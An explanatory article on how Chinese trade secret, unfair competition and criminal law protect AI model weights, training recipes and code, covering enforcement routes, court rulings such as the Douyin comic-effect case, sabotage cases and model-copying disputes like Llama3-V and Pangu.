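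Activity logs record who opened, copied or sent a file, and when. The Shanghai guide suggests making administrators connect through a gateway that records everything they do. Such logs are good for detecting the theft of weights, because copying them produces an unusually large transfer. A model with two trillion weights takes up about two terabytes even at one byte per weight. Logs are much less useful for detecting the theft of a training recipe, which might fit in one photograph of a screen. For that risk, the guide recommends visible watermarks to discourage photographs or hidden ones to help the company trace a leaked image to an employee.

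Courts have accepted fairly ordinary precautions. In December 2025 the Supreme People's Court ruled for a company that had developed a reading device that recognises where a user's finger is pointing. The company's former technology chief had founded a competitor, which three of its core developers then joined. Wu and Zheng report that the company had used confidentiality agreements and controlled access to its code and data through GitLab, a widely used platform for storing and sharing code. The court protected the training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images.

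The same precautions may not be enough for a leading AI lab's weights. Article 9 ties the measures to the value of the secret, so a court could reasonably expect more protection for a file that cost hundreds of millions of yuan to produce. The Shanghai guide, which isn't binding, also recommends more for bigger companies. It recommends agreements, security training and individual accounts for small firms, and adds network isolation and two-step logins for medium-sized ones. For large companies, it also recommends letting staff view the most sensitive material without being able to download it.

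### An invented example

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou has trained a language model and plans to release the weights in two months. All 300 employees have signed confidentiality agreements. The lab keeps the weights in encrypted storage that six people can open, and it keeps its data-mixing recipe in a restricted code repository. A log of 40 failed training runs is on an internal website that every employee can read. The lab described the model's architecture in a paper last spring.

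**The unreleased weights qualify.** Nobody outside the lab has them, a competitor could start selling access to the model the day it obtained them, and the lab strictly limits who can open the file. Article 5 doesn't name weights, but its list is open-ended and includes data, and the Shanghai guide lists model parameters as possible secrets. The weights can qualify even if the lab started from another company's open-weight model, because further training that produces weights others don't know turns public material into new information. Some legal uncertainty remains because a Beijing court protected the parameters of a video effect made by Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, under a general ban on unfair competition rather than trade secret law.

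**The data-mixing recipe also qualifies as a trade secret**, even if every dataset in it is public. A recipe might combine 50% web pages, 25% code, 15% mathematics and 10% books, then double the share of mathematics in the last tenth of training. A rival could download the same datasets without learning these proportions or when to change them.

Two rulings support this conclusion. The recommendation algorithm in the Shenzhen case consisted of publicly known models, but the court protected the particular selection and ranking that its owner had chosen after testing up to tens of thousands of algorithms. In a case about purifying an enzyme from white blood cells, the defendants argued that the technique was already known. The Supreme People's Court answered that the exact steps, ingredients and quantities formed a complete solution, and that separate published fragments did not show that the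 whole was public, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

Patent applications can also destroy trade secrets. In the enzyme case, the defendants disclosed part of the stolen process by applying for patents on it. The Hangzhou lab would likewise lose the secrecy of its recipe if it described the proportions in a patent application. It could not claim a vague idea such as "remove duplicates and add more code" as a secret, since that is common practice. According to the Shanghai guide, a simple combination of basic data, algorithm frameworks and technical components is not secret either.

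**The log of failed runs probably qualifies, but the lab should protect it better.** The log has clear commercial value because, if each run cost 2 million yuan, a competitor could use it to avoid repeating up to 80 million yuan of mistakes. The employees' confidentiality agreements are a recognised protective measure. However, 300 people can read the log for no obvious reason, and a court might find the protection too weak for something so valuable. The lab's position would be much worse if an outside data-labelling firm could also open the website without having agreed to keep its contents confidential.

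**The published architecture doesn't qualify as a trade secret**, because anyone can read the paper, and taking the paper down now would not restore secrecy. In one case, a speech data company sued a competitor for offering 200 hours of its Mandarin recordings as a free download. The first court treated the recordings as a trade secret, but the appeal court found that they had lost their secrecy because the company had itself published the download route and training method on its website. The company still won under the general ban on unfair competition. The Hangzhou lab can keep protecting anything that the paper left out and that readers can't easily work out, such as the code that makes the architecture run efficiently.

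The weights will also stop being a trade secret when the lab releases them in two months. The recipe and the log can remain trade secrets as long as the lab doesn't disclose them and competitors can't readily learn them elsewhere.

### Can a lab define a secret inside a black box?

Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, doubts that the new rules will do much for AI algorithms. The day before they took effect, he told Global Times that many algorithms are black boxes whose details are hard to put into words. He expected their underlying code to be more likely to get protection. He still supported the rules overall and thought they would encourage Chinese companies to develop original algorithms.

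In *Standard for Determining the Secrecy of Algorithmic Trade Secrets*, Xiao and Peng (2024) accept that algorithms can be trade secrets but argue that their complexity and black-box nature make secrecy difficult to establish. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court (2021) has noted that the boundaries of a trade secret are less clear than those of a patent or trademark. The owner of a trade secret has to define it, often after the dispute has begun, whereas a patent owner can point to a published description. Code is easier to define than most trade secrets because a lab can print it out and mark the lines it claims as secret.

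This objection works well against a broad claim to "our model's reasoning method", which nobody could describe clearly, but it is much weaker against a claim to particular weights. The lab has to show which information it owns, how and when it created it, and why it meets the three-part test. It doesn't have to explain why a certain weight is 0.013 and not 0.014, or how the weights together produce a correct answer.

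A lab can identify a weight file by its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one weight produces a different one. The lab can have an independent service record the hash and the date without showing anyone the weights, then later use that record to prove that it had that exact file at that time. Article 4 of the Trade Secret Provisions encourages companies to preserve evidence in this way.

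A hash only matches an identical copy, though, so a thief could defeat it by training the stolen model for a few more minutes. The lab should also keep dated checkpoints, which show how the weights developed from the start of training. Someone who stole only the finished file would find it hard to produce a convincing series of earlier versions.

A lab can likewise define a secret training method precisely by using its configuration records, the files that set the data proportions, the order of training and the code version for each run. The Hangzhou lab could then define its secret as doubling the share of mathematics from 15% to 30% in the last tenth of training, rather than as "our data recipe". Wu and Zheng advise companies to define the code, the dataset and other components separately, and then to claim the complete combination as well. If one component turns out to be public, the rest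 of the claim may survive. According to 网易's *China Trade Secrets*, though, the Supreme People's Court has ruled that judges shouldn't dismiss a case merely because the company submitted technical drawings without specifying which details were secret.

Labs should also be careful with the word "parameters". Liao criticises the court in the Douyin case for counting settings such as the size of the model's image filters as parameters. Developers choose these settings before training, and engineers call them hyperparameters, reserving "parameters" for the numbers the model learns. A claim that confuses the two could leave it unclear whether the lab wants to protect a design, a weight file or both.

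Pan's prediction about code fits the trade secret rulings so far. The Shenzhen court protected a selection and ranking of models, and the Supreme People's Court protected training code and labelled images. People had written, chosen or labelled all of these, whereas training software produces weights automatically. His objection also raises a real problem of proof, because a lab that can define its own weights precisely may still be unable to recognise them in a competitor's product. Liao notes that comparing weights often fails once the copier has trained the model further. In the finger-recognition case, the company couldn't see its competitor's source code, and the court instead accepted a comparison of what the two products did, according to Zhao and Jiang (2026) in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

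## What can be done once a secret has been taken?

A lab that discovers a theft can report it to the market regulator, sue in a civil court or ask the police to open a criminal case. It can use more than one of these routes. According to China Briefing, companies often go to the regulator first, to stop the misuse and secure evidence, and then sue for damages.

| Route | Who decides | What someone must prove | What it can yield | Main weakness |
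|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | A market regulator, usually at city level | That the information is a trade secret and the accused infringed it; similarity plus access can shift the burden | Inspections, seizures, an order to stop, and a fine of up to 5 million yuan | No money for the lab |
| Civil | The courts | The same, with a similar shift of burden, plus the size of the loss or profit | An injunction and damages, up to five times the proven loss or profit in the worst cases | Slow, and a leaked model is hard to value |
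| Criminal | Police, prosecutors and the courts | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually with at least 300,000 yuan in losses or illegal gains | Prison and fines | The lab loses control of the case |

### Reporting a theft to the regulator

The lab has to supply preliminary evidence that it owns a trade secret and specific clues that somebody has infringed it. Suppose the invented Hangzhou lab suspects that a competitor in Shanghai has its data-mixing recipe. To show that the recipe is a secret, it could submit dated configuration files, a list of people with access to the repository, and an estimate of the computing time the recipe saves. As a clue, it might point out that an engineer downloaded the whole repository a week before leaving for the competitor.

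A lab no longer has to show what is in a competitor's code. The 1995 rules required this, which Faegre Drinker's *China Issued New Regulations to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026) calls a huge obstacle because a company could hardly ever see the information its competitor was using.

If the regulator opens a case, its officials may enter the competitor's premises, question staff, copy records, seize property and check bank accounts. The head of the office must approve these steps, and seizures and bank checks need approval at city level or above, according to the translation in China IP Law Update. The officials don't need a judge's warrant. Faegre Drinker warns that the accused company has almost no way to resist, even if the officials are corrupt or the complainant has good connections.

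That is a danger for an AI lab because officials searching for a stolen secret could leave with a copy of the lab's own unreleased code. The Trade Secret Provisions forbid fabricated complaints and require officials to keep what they learn confidential, but even an innocent lab has to let the officials in.

If the regulator finds infringement, it orders the offender to stop, confiscates any illegal gains and imposes a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. The fine is 1 million to 5 million yuan in serious cases, such as those that cause large direct losses, endanger national interests or involve a second offence within two years of a penalty.

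The order to stop normally lasts until the information is no longer secret, and the regulator can tell the offender to delete its copies. This works well for stolen weights, but a competitor with a stolen recipe may already have used it to train a model before the order arrives. Article 25 lets the regulator order the destruction of products that contain the secret, but the competitor could argue that its model benefited from the recipe without containing it.

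When market regulators fine someone for taking a trade secret, the money goes to the state, so the lab gets no compensation. Few companies have used this route. Of the 11,036 unfair competition cases that market regulators handled in 2024, only 120 involved trade secrets. China Briefing blames low fines and the regulators' weak powers. Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026) reports an increase in the maximum fine from 200,000 yuan.

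The 1995 rules set that limit, but the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has allowed fines of up to 5 million yuan since 2019. Low fines therefore can't explain much of the shortage of cases in 2024. The easier evidence rules seem more likely to bring in new complaints.

### Two labs with similar code

Article 20 helps a lab that can't prove how its secret reached a competitor. The regulator may find infringement if evidence shows that the competitor had a way to obtain the secret and is using substantially the same information. The competitor then has to show that it obtained or used the information lawfully.

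Suppose officials compare the two labs' data-mixing programs and find that 70% of the lines match. Much of the overlap may be innocent, because both labs could have started from the same open-source training software. The officials should set the public code aside and compare the rest. Say 400 lines remain, and in both programs they double the share of mathematics in the last tenth of training, apply 11 filters in the same order and contain the same misspelt variable name. The misspelling has no value in itself, but two teams are unlikely to make it independently. The engineer's download shows that the Shanghai lab had a way to get the code, so it now has to explain where its version came from.

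Suppose a lab is accused of using a 400-line program that a new engineer took from his former employer. The lab's best evidence would be its version history, the record that a coding platform keeps of every change. If the history shows the program developing over several months before the engineer arrived, the lab has a good defence, because independent development is lawful. If all 400 lines appeared in one upload two weeks after he joined, the lab will probably lose, even if nobody saw him copy anything. The lab can't simply blame him, because a company that uses a secret also infringes if it should have known that an employee had taken it from a former employer.

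Both conditions must be met for the burden to shift. If the engineer had worked only on images and nobody else connected the two labs, the matching code would be suspicious but not enough under Article 20. Access wouldn't be enough either if the Shanghai program did the same job in a clearly different way.

The rule is riskiest when the secret is close to ordinary good practice. Two competent labs might both discover that extra mathematics helps near the end of training. An honest lab that kept poor records could then struggle to prove it made the discovery itself.

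Law firms read the rule slightly differently. Faegre Drinker suggests that the accused now bears more of the burden of proof on similarity. Morgan Lewis takes the narrower view that the complainant must first produce evidence of both similarity and access. This view fits the wording of Article 20 better, although officials can now gather some of that evidence during an inspection.

Beijing's courts had already used similar reasoning in the dispute over Douyin's comic effect, which turns people into cartoon characters. The effect appeared in June 2020, and a competitor launched its own version seven weeks later. According to *科技法治典型案例集* (2026), a casebook published by an office of Beijing's Communist Party committee, experts who compared the two models found very similar structures and technical settings, and the same flaws in the pictures.

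The competitor said an outside firm had developed its model independently, but it couldn't produce adequate records of the work. The Chaoyang District People's Court ordered it to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court rejected its appeal. A lab could expect a similar argument in a trade secret case, although this wasn't a trade secret ruling.

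None of this helps a company that can't show its information was confidential. In July 2024 an employee of a Beijing insurer uploaded a table of audit problems to an outside AI tool, and the insurer dismissed her for leaking company secrets. The Chaoyang court found that the insurer had never banned such tools and had failed to prove that the table was confidential. According to City News Service's *Worker Fired for Using AI at Work Wins 46,000 Yuan*, the court ordered the insurer to keep employing her and pay her more than 46,000 yuan. This was an employment dispute, but a lab that never labelled its files as confidential would have the same trouble proving a theft.

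### Suing for damages

A civil court can order a competitor to stop using a secret, sometimes before the trial. It can also award damages based on the owner's loss or the infringer's profit. If the owner can't prove either figure, the court can award up to 5 million yuan at its discretion.

For deliberate and serious infringement, the court can award punitive damages of up to five times the lab's proven loss or the infringer's proven profit. A lab that proves a loss of 20 million yuan could therefore receive up to 100 million. If it could prove neither its loss nor the infringer's profit, it could receive at most 5 million, because the multiplier doesn't apply to damages set at the court's discretion.

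Leaked models are particularly hard to value. The lab still has its own copy, so its loss isn't the same as what it spent on training. If it was going to publish the weights in two months, it may have lost little more than two months of exclusive use. The infringer's profit may not help either, because if the infringer is a young lab that is losing money, there is no profit to base damages on. Judges can also consider what the owner would have charged for a licence, but labs rarely license unreleased weights, so there are few prices to compare.

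When an infringement has made a secret public, a 2020 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court lets judges consider the secret's development cost, the income it would have brought and how long the owner would have kept its lead. This could help a lab whose recipe ends up on the internet. A defendant would answer that leads in AI are short and that competitors would soon have discovered the recipe anyway.

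Courts can award far more when they can trace the infringer's income from a product. In another case from the Beijing casebook, a manager at a seed company helped set up a rival firm and diverted the rights to a maize variety to it. The court used the rival's continuing income to calculate damages and awarded 38 million yuan, plus about 1 million in costs. That claim concerned the manager's duty of loyalty rather than trade secrets. Income is also harder to trace to a training recipe than to a maize variety with its own sales figures, because the recipe is one of many things that make a model sell.

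The Supreme People's Court revised its interpretation on punitive damages in April 2026, effective 1 May. According to DLA Piper's *China Strengthens Trade Secret Protections* (2026), signs that an infringement was deliberate now include repeating it after a settlement and using shell companies to avoid liability. If infringement is a company's main business, courts may also base damages on its operating profit instead of its net profit. Operating profit is calculated before costs such as interest and tax, so it is usually higher. This profit rule would do little against a large lab that used one stolen method among hundreds of legitimate ones, or against a lab with no operating profit.

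Civil cases can also take too long. In early 2020, a maker of software for tracking medicines sued over pirated copies, and the Supreme People's Court gave its final judgment only in 2024. A language model stolen in 2020 would have been long out of date by then.

### Going to the police

Article 219 of China's Criminal Law makes serious trade secret infringement a crime. Under a judicial interpretation in force since April 2025, infringement generally counts as serious if the owner's losses or the offender's illegal gains reach 300,000 yuan. The offender can then get up to three years in prison. If the amount reaches 3 million yuan, the prison term is three to ten years.

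These amounts are small for a leading AI lab. In the Hangzhou example, a single failed training run cost 2 million yuan. The interpretation also allows loss to be measured by a reasonable licence fee when a thief has obtained a secret but hasn't yet used or disclosed it, so police don't have to wait for a competing product to appear.

Article 219-1, added in 2021, covers anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides trade secrets for any foreign organisation or person, not just a government. The sentence is up to five years in prison, or at least five years in serious cases. The basic offence doesn't require a minimum loss, so an engineer who emailed an unreleased recipe to a foreign company in the hope of a job could commit it even if the company deleted the message.

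Criminal penalties can be severe, as a case about radio chips at the Shanghai No. 3 Intermediate People's Court shows. A former department head at a semiconductor company had started a competitor, recruited more than a dozen colleagues and used their old employer's technology. The court convicted all 14 defendants and imposed prison sentences of up to six years and fines of 200,000 to 3 million yuan, according to DLA Piper. The case also shows one way to value stolen technology, which is to estimate its licence fee. Assessors put that fee at more than 317 million yuan.

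Proving such a case takes a lot of work. The Beijing casebook describes the prosecution of a company that made security scanners. Its founder had been head of international business at another scanner company, and three of that company's engineers joined him. Prosecutors in Haidian, a district of Beijing, had 748 gigabytes of technical files and no confessions. They rebuilt the software's development on a virtual machine and searched millions of lines of change logs to find who first uploaded which code.

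The prosecutors charged the company and the four men in January 2022. In June 2024 the Haidian District People's Court found that they had caused losses of 22.14 million yuan. It sentenced the men to between ten months and five years, suspended some of the sentences and fined the company. The final ruling came on 31 December 2024, almost three years after the charges.

As the scanner case shows, an AI lab could one day use its change logs to identify a thief, so it should store them where departing engineers can't alter them. It should also expect a harder test in a criminal court than in a civil one, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can't rely on the burden of proof shifting to the defendant. The scanner company's old rival had already won damages in a civil case, but according to the casebook, criminal courts can't automatically adopt the facts found in a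 civil judgment.

The lab also has little say over what happens next, including which crime is charged. In the medicine-tracking case, four people sold pirated software with the help of insiders who generated activation codes. Prosecutors thought this was both trade secret infringement and criminal copyright infringement, and chose the copyright charge because it carried the heavier penalty. The Chaoyang court sentenced the four to between ten months and four years. The defendants had paid the owner more than 3 million yuan before trial.

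None of these prosecutions involved the weights of a large language model. The closest public rulings on AI are the civil ones about Douyin's effect, the news app's algorithm and the reading device, and they don't establish how a court would value a stolen frontier model. Courts can hear trade secret cases in private and don't publish every judgment, so a shortage of public cases wouldn't prove that such thefts are rare.

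### Sabotage at ByteDance and elsewhere

Trade secret law covers people who obtain, disclose or use a secret. A person who ruins a training run can cost a lab just as much without doing any of those things.

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, who it said had deliberately disrupted his team's model training by tampering with code. It later sued him in the Haidian District People's Court. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that the company sought 8 million yuan in compensation, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* notes that it was unusual to sue an intern for so much. ByteDance said that rumours of millions of dollars in losses and more than 8,000 affected chips were seriously exaggerated.

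The result became widely known in October 2026, when Bloomberg interviewed Tian. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* (2026) reports from the interview that the court found he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and give up all his wages. The award was one sixteenth of the compensation ByteDance had demanded.

Tian admitted he was wrong to shut down another intern's program. He said he wanted to free computing power for other researchers, and also called his behaviour tit for tat. ByteDance did not comment on his dismissal. The episode doesn't seem to have ended his career, since investors have put about $30 million into his new AI company, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*.

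An engineer surnamed Wang, who worked on AI-made short dramas at a company in Beijing's Dongcheng district, fared much worse. The company had told his department to move its files off a shared server cluster and stop using it. In September 2024 he logged in with his old password and entered a command to delete the files of the department that made AI games. The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff stopped it, and it erased 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models for generating 3D objects and video.

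Wang said he thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found messages in which he had promised an acquaintance the use of his employer's computing power, and concluded that he was clearing space for the acquaintance's model. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and a higher court rejected his appeal. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes the case as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

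Wang received a longer sentence than anyone in the scanner case, although he had sold nothing to a competitor. The court ordered him to pay only 204,000 yuan in compensation. Neither employer could expect much money from one individual, so backups and prompt removal of old accounts would have helped Wang's company more than the right to sue him.

### When the information is a state secret

If commercial information is also a state secret, Article 28 of the Trade Secret Provisions places it under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, whose current version took effect on 1 May 2024. A state secret is information, including scientific or technical information, that concerns national security or national interests and that an authorised body has restricted to certain people for a certain time through a legal procedure. A training recipe might qualify if a lab developed it under a classified military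 contract, but its value alone doesn't make it a state secret.

The accused loses several defences when the case involves state secrets rather than trade secrets. A departing engineer accused of taking a trade secret could argue that the recipe had no commercial value or that the lab had protected it badly. Commercial value doesn't matter in a state secrets case, and the national or provincial secrecy authority settles disputes over whether the information is secret and how highly to classify it. Leaking a state secret through serious carelessness can also be a crime.

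Cases involving state secrets also follow a harsher procedure. State security officers may take over the investigation. If they suspect a crime against national security, a detained suspect's lawyer needs their permission to visit during the investigation. The court hears any evidence about state secrets in private. Providing state secrets to a foreign organisation normally carries a sentence of five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can lead to life imprisonment or death. The lab can't settle the matter privately, and may itself be investigated for failing to protect the information.

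A state-secrets investigation can lead to commercial charges. In July 2009 state security officers in Shanghai detained Stern Hu, an Australian executive at the mining company Rio Tinto, and three colleagues on suspicion of stealing state secrets. Prosecutors later charged them instead with infringing trade secrets and taking bribes. A Shanghai court sentenced Hu to ten years in prison in March 2010, after he had spent almost nine months in custody.

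## What protects a model after it has been published or put on sale?

Once a lab publishes a model, trade secret law stops covering whatever outsiders can read in it. The lab then has to rely on its licence, copyright in its code and the general ban on unfair competition. How much trade secret protection it loses depends on what it releases.

| How the lab releases the model | What outsiders get | Main protection left |
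|---|---|---|
| Weights to download | The whole model | Licence terms, copyright in the accompanying code, the ban on unfair competition |
| A model inside a phone app | A model file, often encrypted | The app's terms, the ban on unfair competition, and weakened trade secret protection |
| An online service | Answers only | Trade secret protection for the weights, terms of service, the ban on unfair competition |

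Trade secret protection is weaker for a model inside an app because competitors may study products they have obtained lawfully. Article 15 of the Trade Secret Provisions, in China IP Law Update's translation, generally allows people to take apart and analyse a product obtained through public channels to learn how it works. Competitors still may not break into the developer's servers or bribe its staff.

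### Licences and copyright

A licence for open weights sets the conditions for using them. The MIT licence, a short standard text that many software developers use, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Some labs add other conditions, such as displaying the model's name.

Licences work best where copying would be illegal without permission. This is true of source code, which remains under copyright after it is published. A company that copies a lab's published code and ignores the licence therefore risks a copyright claim.

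A model's weights are harder to protect by copyright, because training software sets them automatically. *人工智能3.0* (2025), a collection of articles from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, suggests that copyright is more likely to cover a model's structure, since people design it and write it in code.

The lab can also enforce its licence as a contract, but only against people who accepted it. Suppose the invented Hangzhou lab releases its weights on condition that commercial users credit it. It could sue a company that downloaded the weights from its website and didn't credit the lab, but it would have more trouble with a company that got them from a stranger and never saw the conditions.

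The ban on unfair competition may help protect a model after release. In the dispute over 200 hours of Mandarin recordings, the speech data company's open licence required users to credit the company and ruled out commercial use. Its competitor claimed to have followed those rules. According to the Beijing casebook, the court treated compliance with the licence as an important test of whether the competitor had respected business ethics, and found that it hadn't. It awarded the company only 100,000 yuan, plus 2,300 yuan in costs.

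### The Douyin case

Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law is a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and respect business ethics. Douyin used it to protect the model behind its comic effect. The Beijing casebook describes the result as China's first final judgment to protect an AI model's structure and parameters.

Making the model took a lot of human work. According to Zhong Lun, Douyin first settled on a style and hired artists to draw cartoon versions of more than 50,000 photographs. Its engineers then modified CycleGAN, a published design for converting pictures from one style to another, and trained it on the pairs of photographs and drawings. They kept adjusting the model and the training pairs, and artists corrected by hand the flaws the engineers couldn't remove.

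The competitor was Yiruike, which runs the camera app B612. Nobody proved how a near-identical model got into its app. Experts said technicians could extract a model from an app, decrypt it and read its structure and parameters. Zhong Lun considers extraction the only reasonably likely explanation, because there was no evidence of hacking or of employees moving between the companies.

The experts found that the two apps produced similar cartoons from the same photograph, while other companies' tools produced clearly different ones. They also compared the models' overall structure, the data in the layers that detect visual patterns, the picture resolution, and the formulas that determine how strongly each unit passes on a signal. Douyin had adapted its model to one Japanese comic style, so the model differed noticeably from others of the same general type. Yiruike's model matched Douyin's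 except in details that barely affected the pictures.

This evidence was much stronger than a resemblance between cartoons, because two companies could easily choose the same popular style but would be unlikely to make the same series of technical choices to produce it. Yiruike also had no adequate development records, so the court concluded that it had very probably used Douyin's model directly.

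The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on 31 March 2025, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). It found that Douyin had a competitive interest in the model because it had invested heavily in it and gained users and income as a result. Yiruike had avoided the cost of the drawings and the training, then competed for the same users with a close substitute. The court held that using another developer's trained structure and parameters without permission violated accepted ethics in the AI industry. It also worried that tolerating such free riding would discourage innovation.

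Douyin had asked for 5 million yuan in damages and more than 240,000 yuan in costs, so the total award of 1.6 million yuan was less than a third of its claim.

The Douyin case leaves open whether copyright can protect a model's weights. Zhong Lun explains that Douyin had claimed copyright in the cartoon pictures and videos, not in the weights. The first court rejected the claim, neither side appealed on that point, and the higher court didn't consider it. National Law Review overstates the ruling when it reports that Douyin's model was not entitled to copyright protection.

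Douyin was probably wise not to bring a trade secret claim. If Yiruike had extracted the model from the public app, it could have argued that it had lawfully analysed a product. The general clause let Douyin avoid this defence. The two rules are compatible if a competitor may study a model to learn from it but may not put the extracted model into its own product.

The ruling is less useful to labs that publish their weights. Yiruike had no permission to use Douyin's model, but a lab that chooses the MIT licence gives everyone permission. It could rely on the case only against a user who had broken the licence. The Beijing casebook also warns that the general clause can't solve every problem. It says courts should accept similarities that come from public techniques or lawful improvements, and leave developers room to build on earlier work.

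Yiruike also argued that Douyin had trained its model on unlawfully obtained data and so deserved no protection. The appeal court rejected this because Yiruike hadn't shown a direct connection between the photographs of faces and the structure and parameters in dispute. Another defendant might produce better evidence. Zhong Lun thinks a developer that trained on unlawfully obtained data could still have a protected interest, but might fail to get an injunction or damages.

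### Proving that one model came from another

A model fingerprint is a feature that survives copying and is very unlikely to arise from independent training. Investigators can look for one in a model's weights or in its behaviour. The 2024 dispute over Llama3-V involved both.

Two Stanford students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, promoted Llama3-V, a model that could interpret pictures, and it soon attracted attention around the world. Other developers then noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing startup ModelBest. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the two models had the same structure and configuration file.

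The most striking evidence came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient Chinese texts on strips of bamboo that the Chinese team had trained its model to read. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist on the team, told Xinhua that the team had scanned and labelled the characters itself and had never published that data. He said Llama3-V could also read the slips and made the same mistakes as the team's model (interview carried in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*).

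According to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024), Sharma and Garg apologised four days after the launch and acknowledged that the architectures were very similar. They admitted that they should have checked the work more carefully, but said they had only promoted the model and that a third team member, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code. The team took the model offline and said it couldn't reach Aljadery for a statement.

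This is a strong case because the data was unpublished. If both teams had trained on the same public pictures of the slips, they might have made some of the same mistakes independently. Suppose the original model misreads ten characters, and an unrelated model has a 10% chance of repeating each mistake. The chance of it repeating all ten is one in ten billion. But if the characters are easy to confuse and the chance is 70% for each, an unrelated model would repeat all ten almost 3% of the time. A good test therefore uses mistakes that an unrelated model is unlikely to make.

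A lab can also plant a fingerprint in a model before publishing it, for example by training the model to answer a meaningless question with a meaningless phrase. If another company's model gives the same answer, the lab has good reason to suspect copying. But someone who finds the planted answer can train the model to stop giving it.

**Comparing weights**

BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between the two models' weights formed a bell curve centred close to zero. In an invented example, four weights are 0.412, −0.130, 0.275 and −0.508 in the original, and 0.414, −0.133, 0.274 and −0.506 in the suspected copy. The differences are 0.002, −0.003, −0.001 and 0.002, which average zero. Someone could produce this pattern by copying the original's weights and adding a little random noise. Independently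 trained models usually start from different random numbers, so their weights should differ far more.

A copier can defeat this comparison by reordering the units inside a layer, then rearranging the next layer to match. The model gives the same answers as before, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. Investigators can instead compare statistics that don't depend on the order, such as how widely the weights in each layer spread around their average.

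These statistics have their own weakness, which the next example shows by comparing the spread in five layers of three invented models. A correlation of 1 means the spread rises and falls in exactly the same pattern as in the original, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

| Layer | Original | Suspected copy | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
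| 3 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| Correlation with the original | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The suspected copy scores 0.98, but the unrelated model also scores high, at 0.91. In all three models, the middle layers have the widest spread. If similar designs and training methods tend to produce that pattern, a high correlation may show only that two labs build models in similar ways.

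Investigators therefore need to test many pairs of models whose histories they know before deciding what counts as a match. Even a fairly accurate test can mislead them if they compare a model with many others. If the test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs and they compare a new model with 200 unrelated ones, the chance of at least one false match is about 87%.

Shared ancestry can also make a model look copied when it wasn't. As its name indicates, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 is descended from Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Two teams that both start from Llama 3 will produce related weights even if neither copies the other. Investigators have to compare both models with their common ancestor and look for changes that only those two models share.

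**Pangu and Qwen**

The same doubts apply to an accusation against Huawei, which published a language model called Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that the model showed an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

HonestAGI had compared the distribution of the attention parameters, the weights that help a model identify which words in a text are related. The paper's title claimed that further training was not enough to hide a stolen model. The Decoder reports that the paper later disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site where HonestAGI had posted it, though an archived copy remained.

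Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said it had developed Pangu independently, not by further training another company's model, and had made important innovations in the architecture. It said Pangu was the first large model of its kind built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports.

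The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that Huawei used Qwen's weights. The use of open-source code doesn't prove it either, since two models can share code without sharing weights. The evidence in the Llama3-V dispute was much stronger, because Llama3-V shared a rare ability that the Chinese team had taught its own model with unpublished data.

Even if HonestAGI was right, Huawei may not have broken the law. Alibaba had published Qwen 2.5 14B under a licence that let other companies build on it, provided they kept the required notices. The accusation was embarrassing mainly because Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work.

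### Kimi inside Cursor

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer called Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that displays requests and found Kimi's identifier in readable text, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*.

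Moonshot's staff examined the tokenizer in Cursor's Composer 2, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes. They found it identical to Kimi's and publicly asked whether Cursor had followed the licence, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* A matching tokenizer is only supporting evidence that one model was built on another, because developers can reuse a tokenizer without the weights. Cursor soon confirmed, however, that it had started from Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

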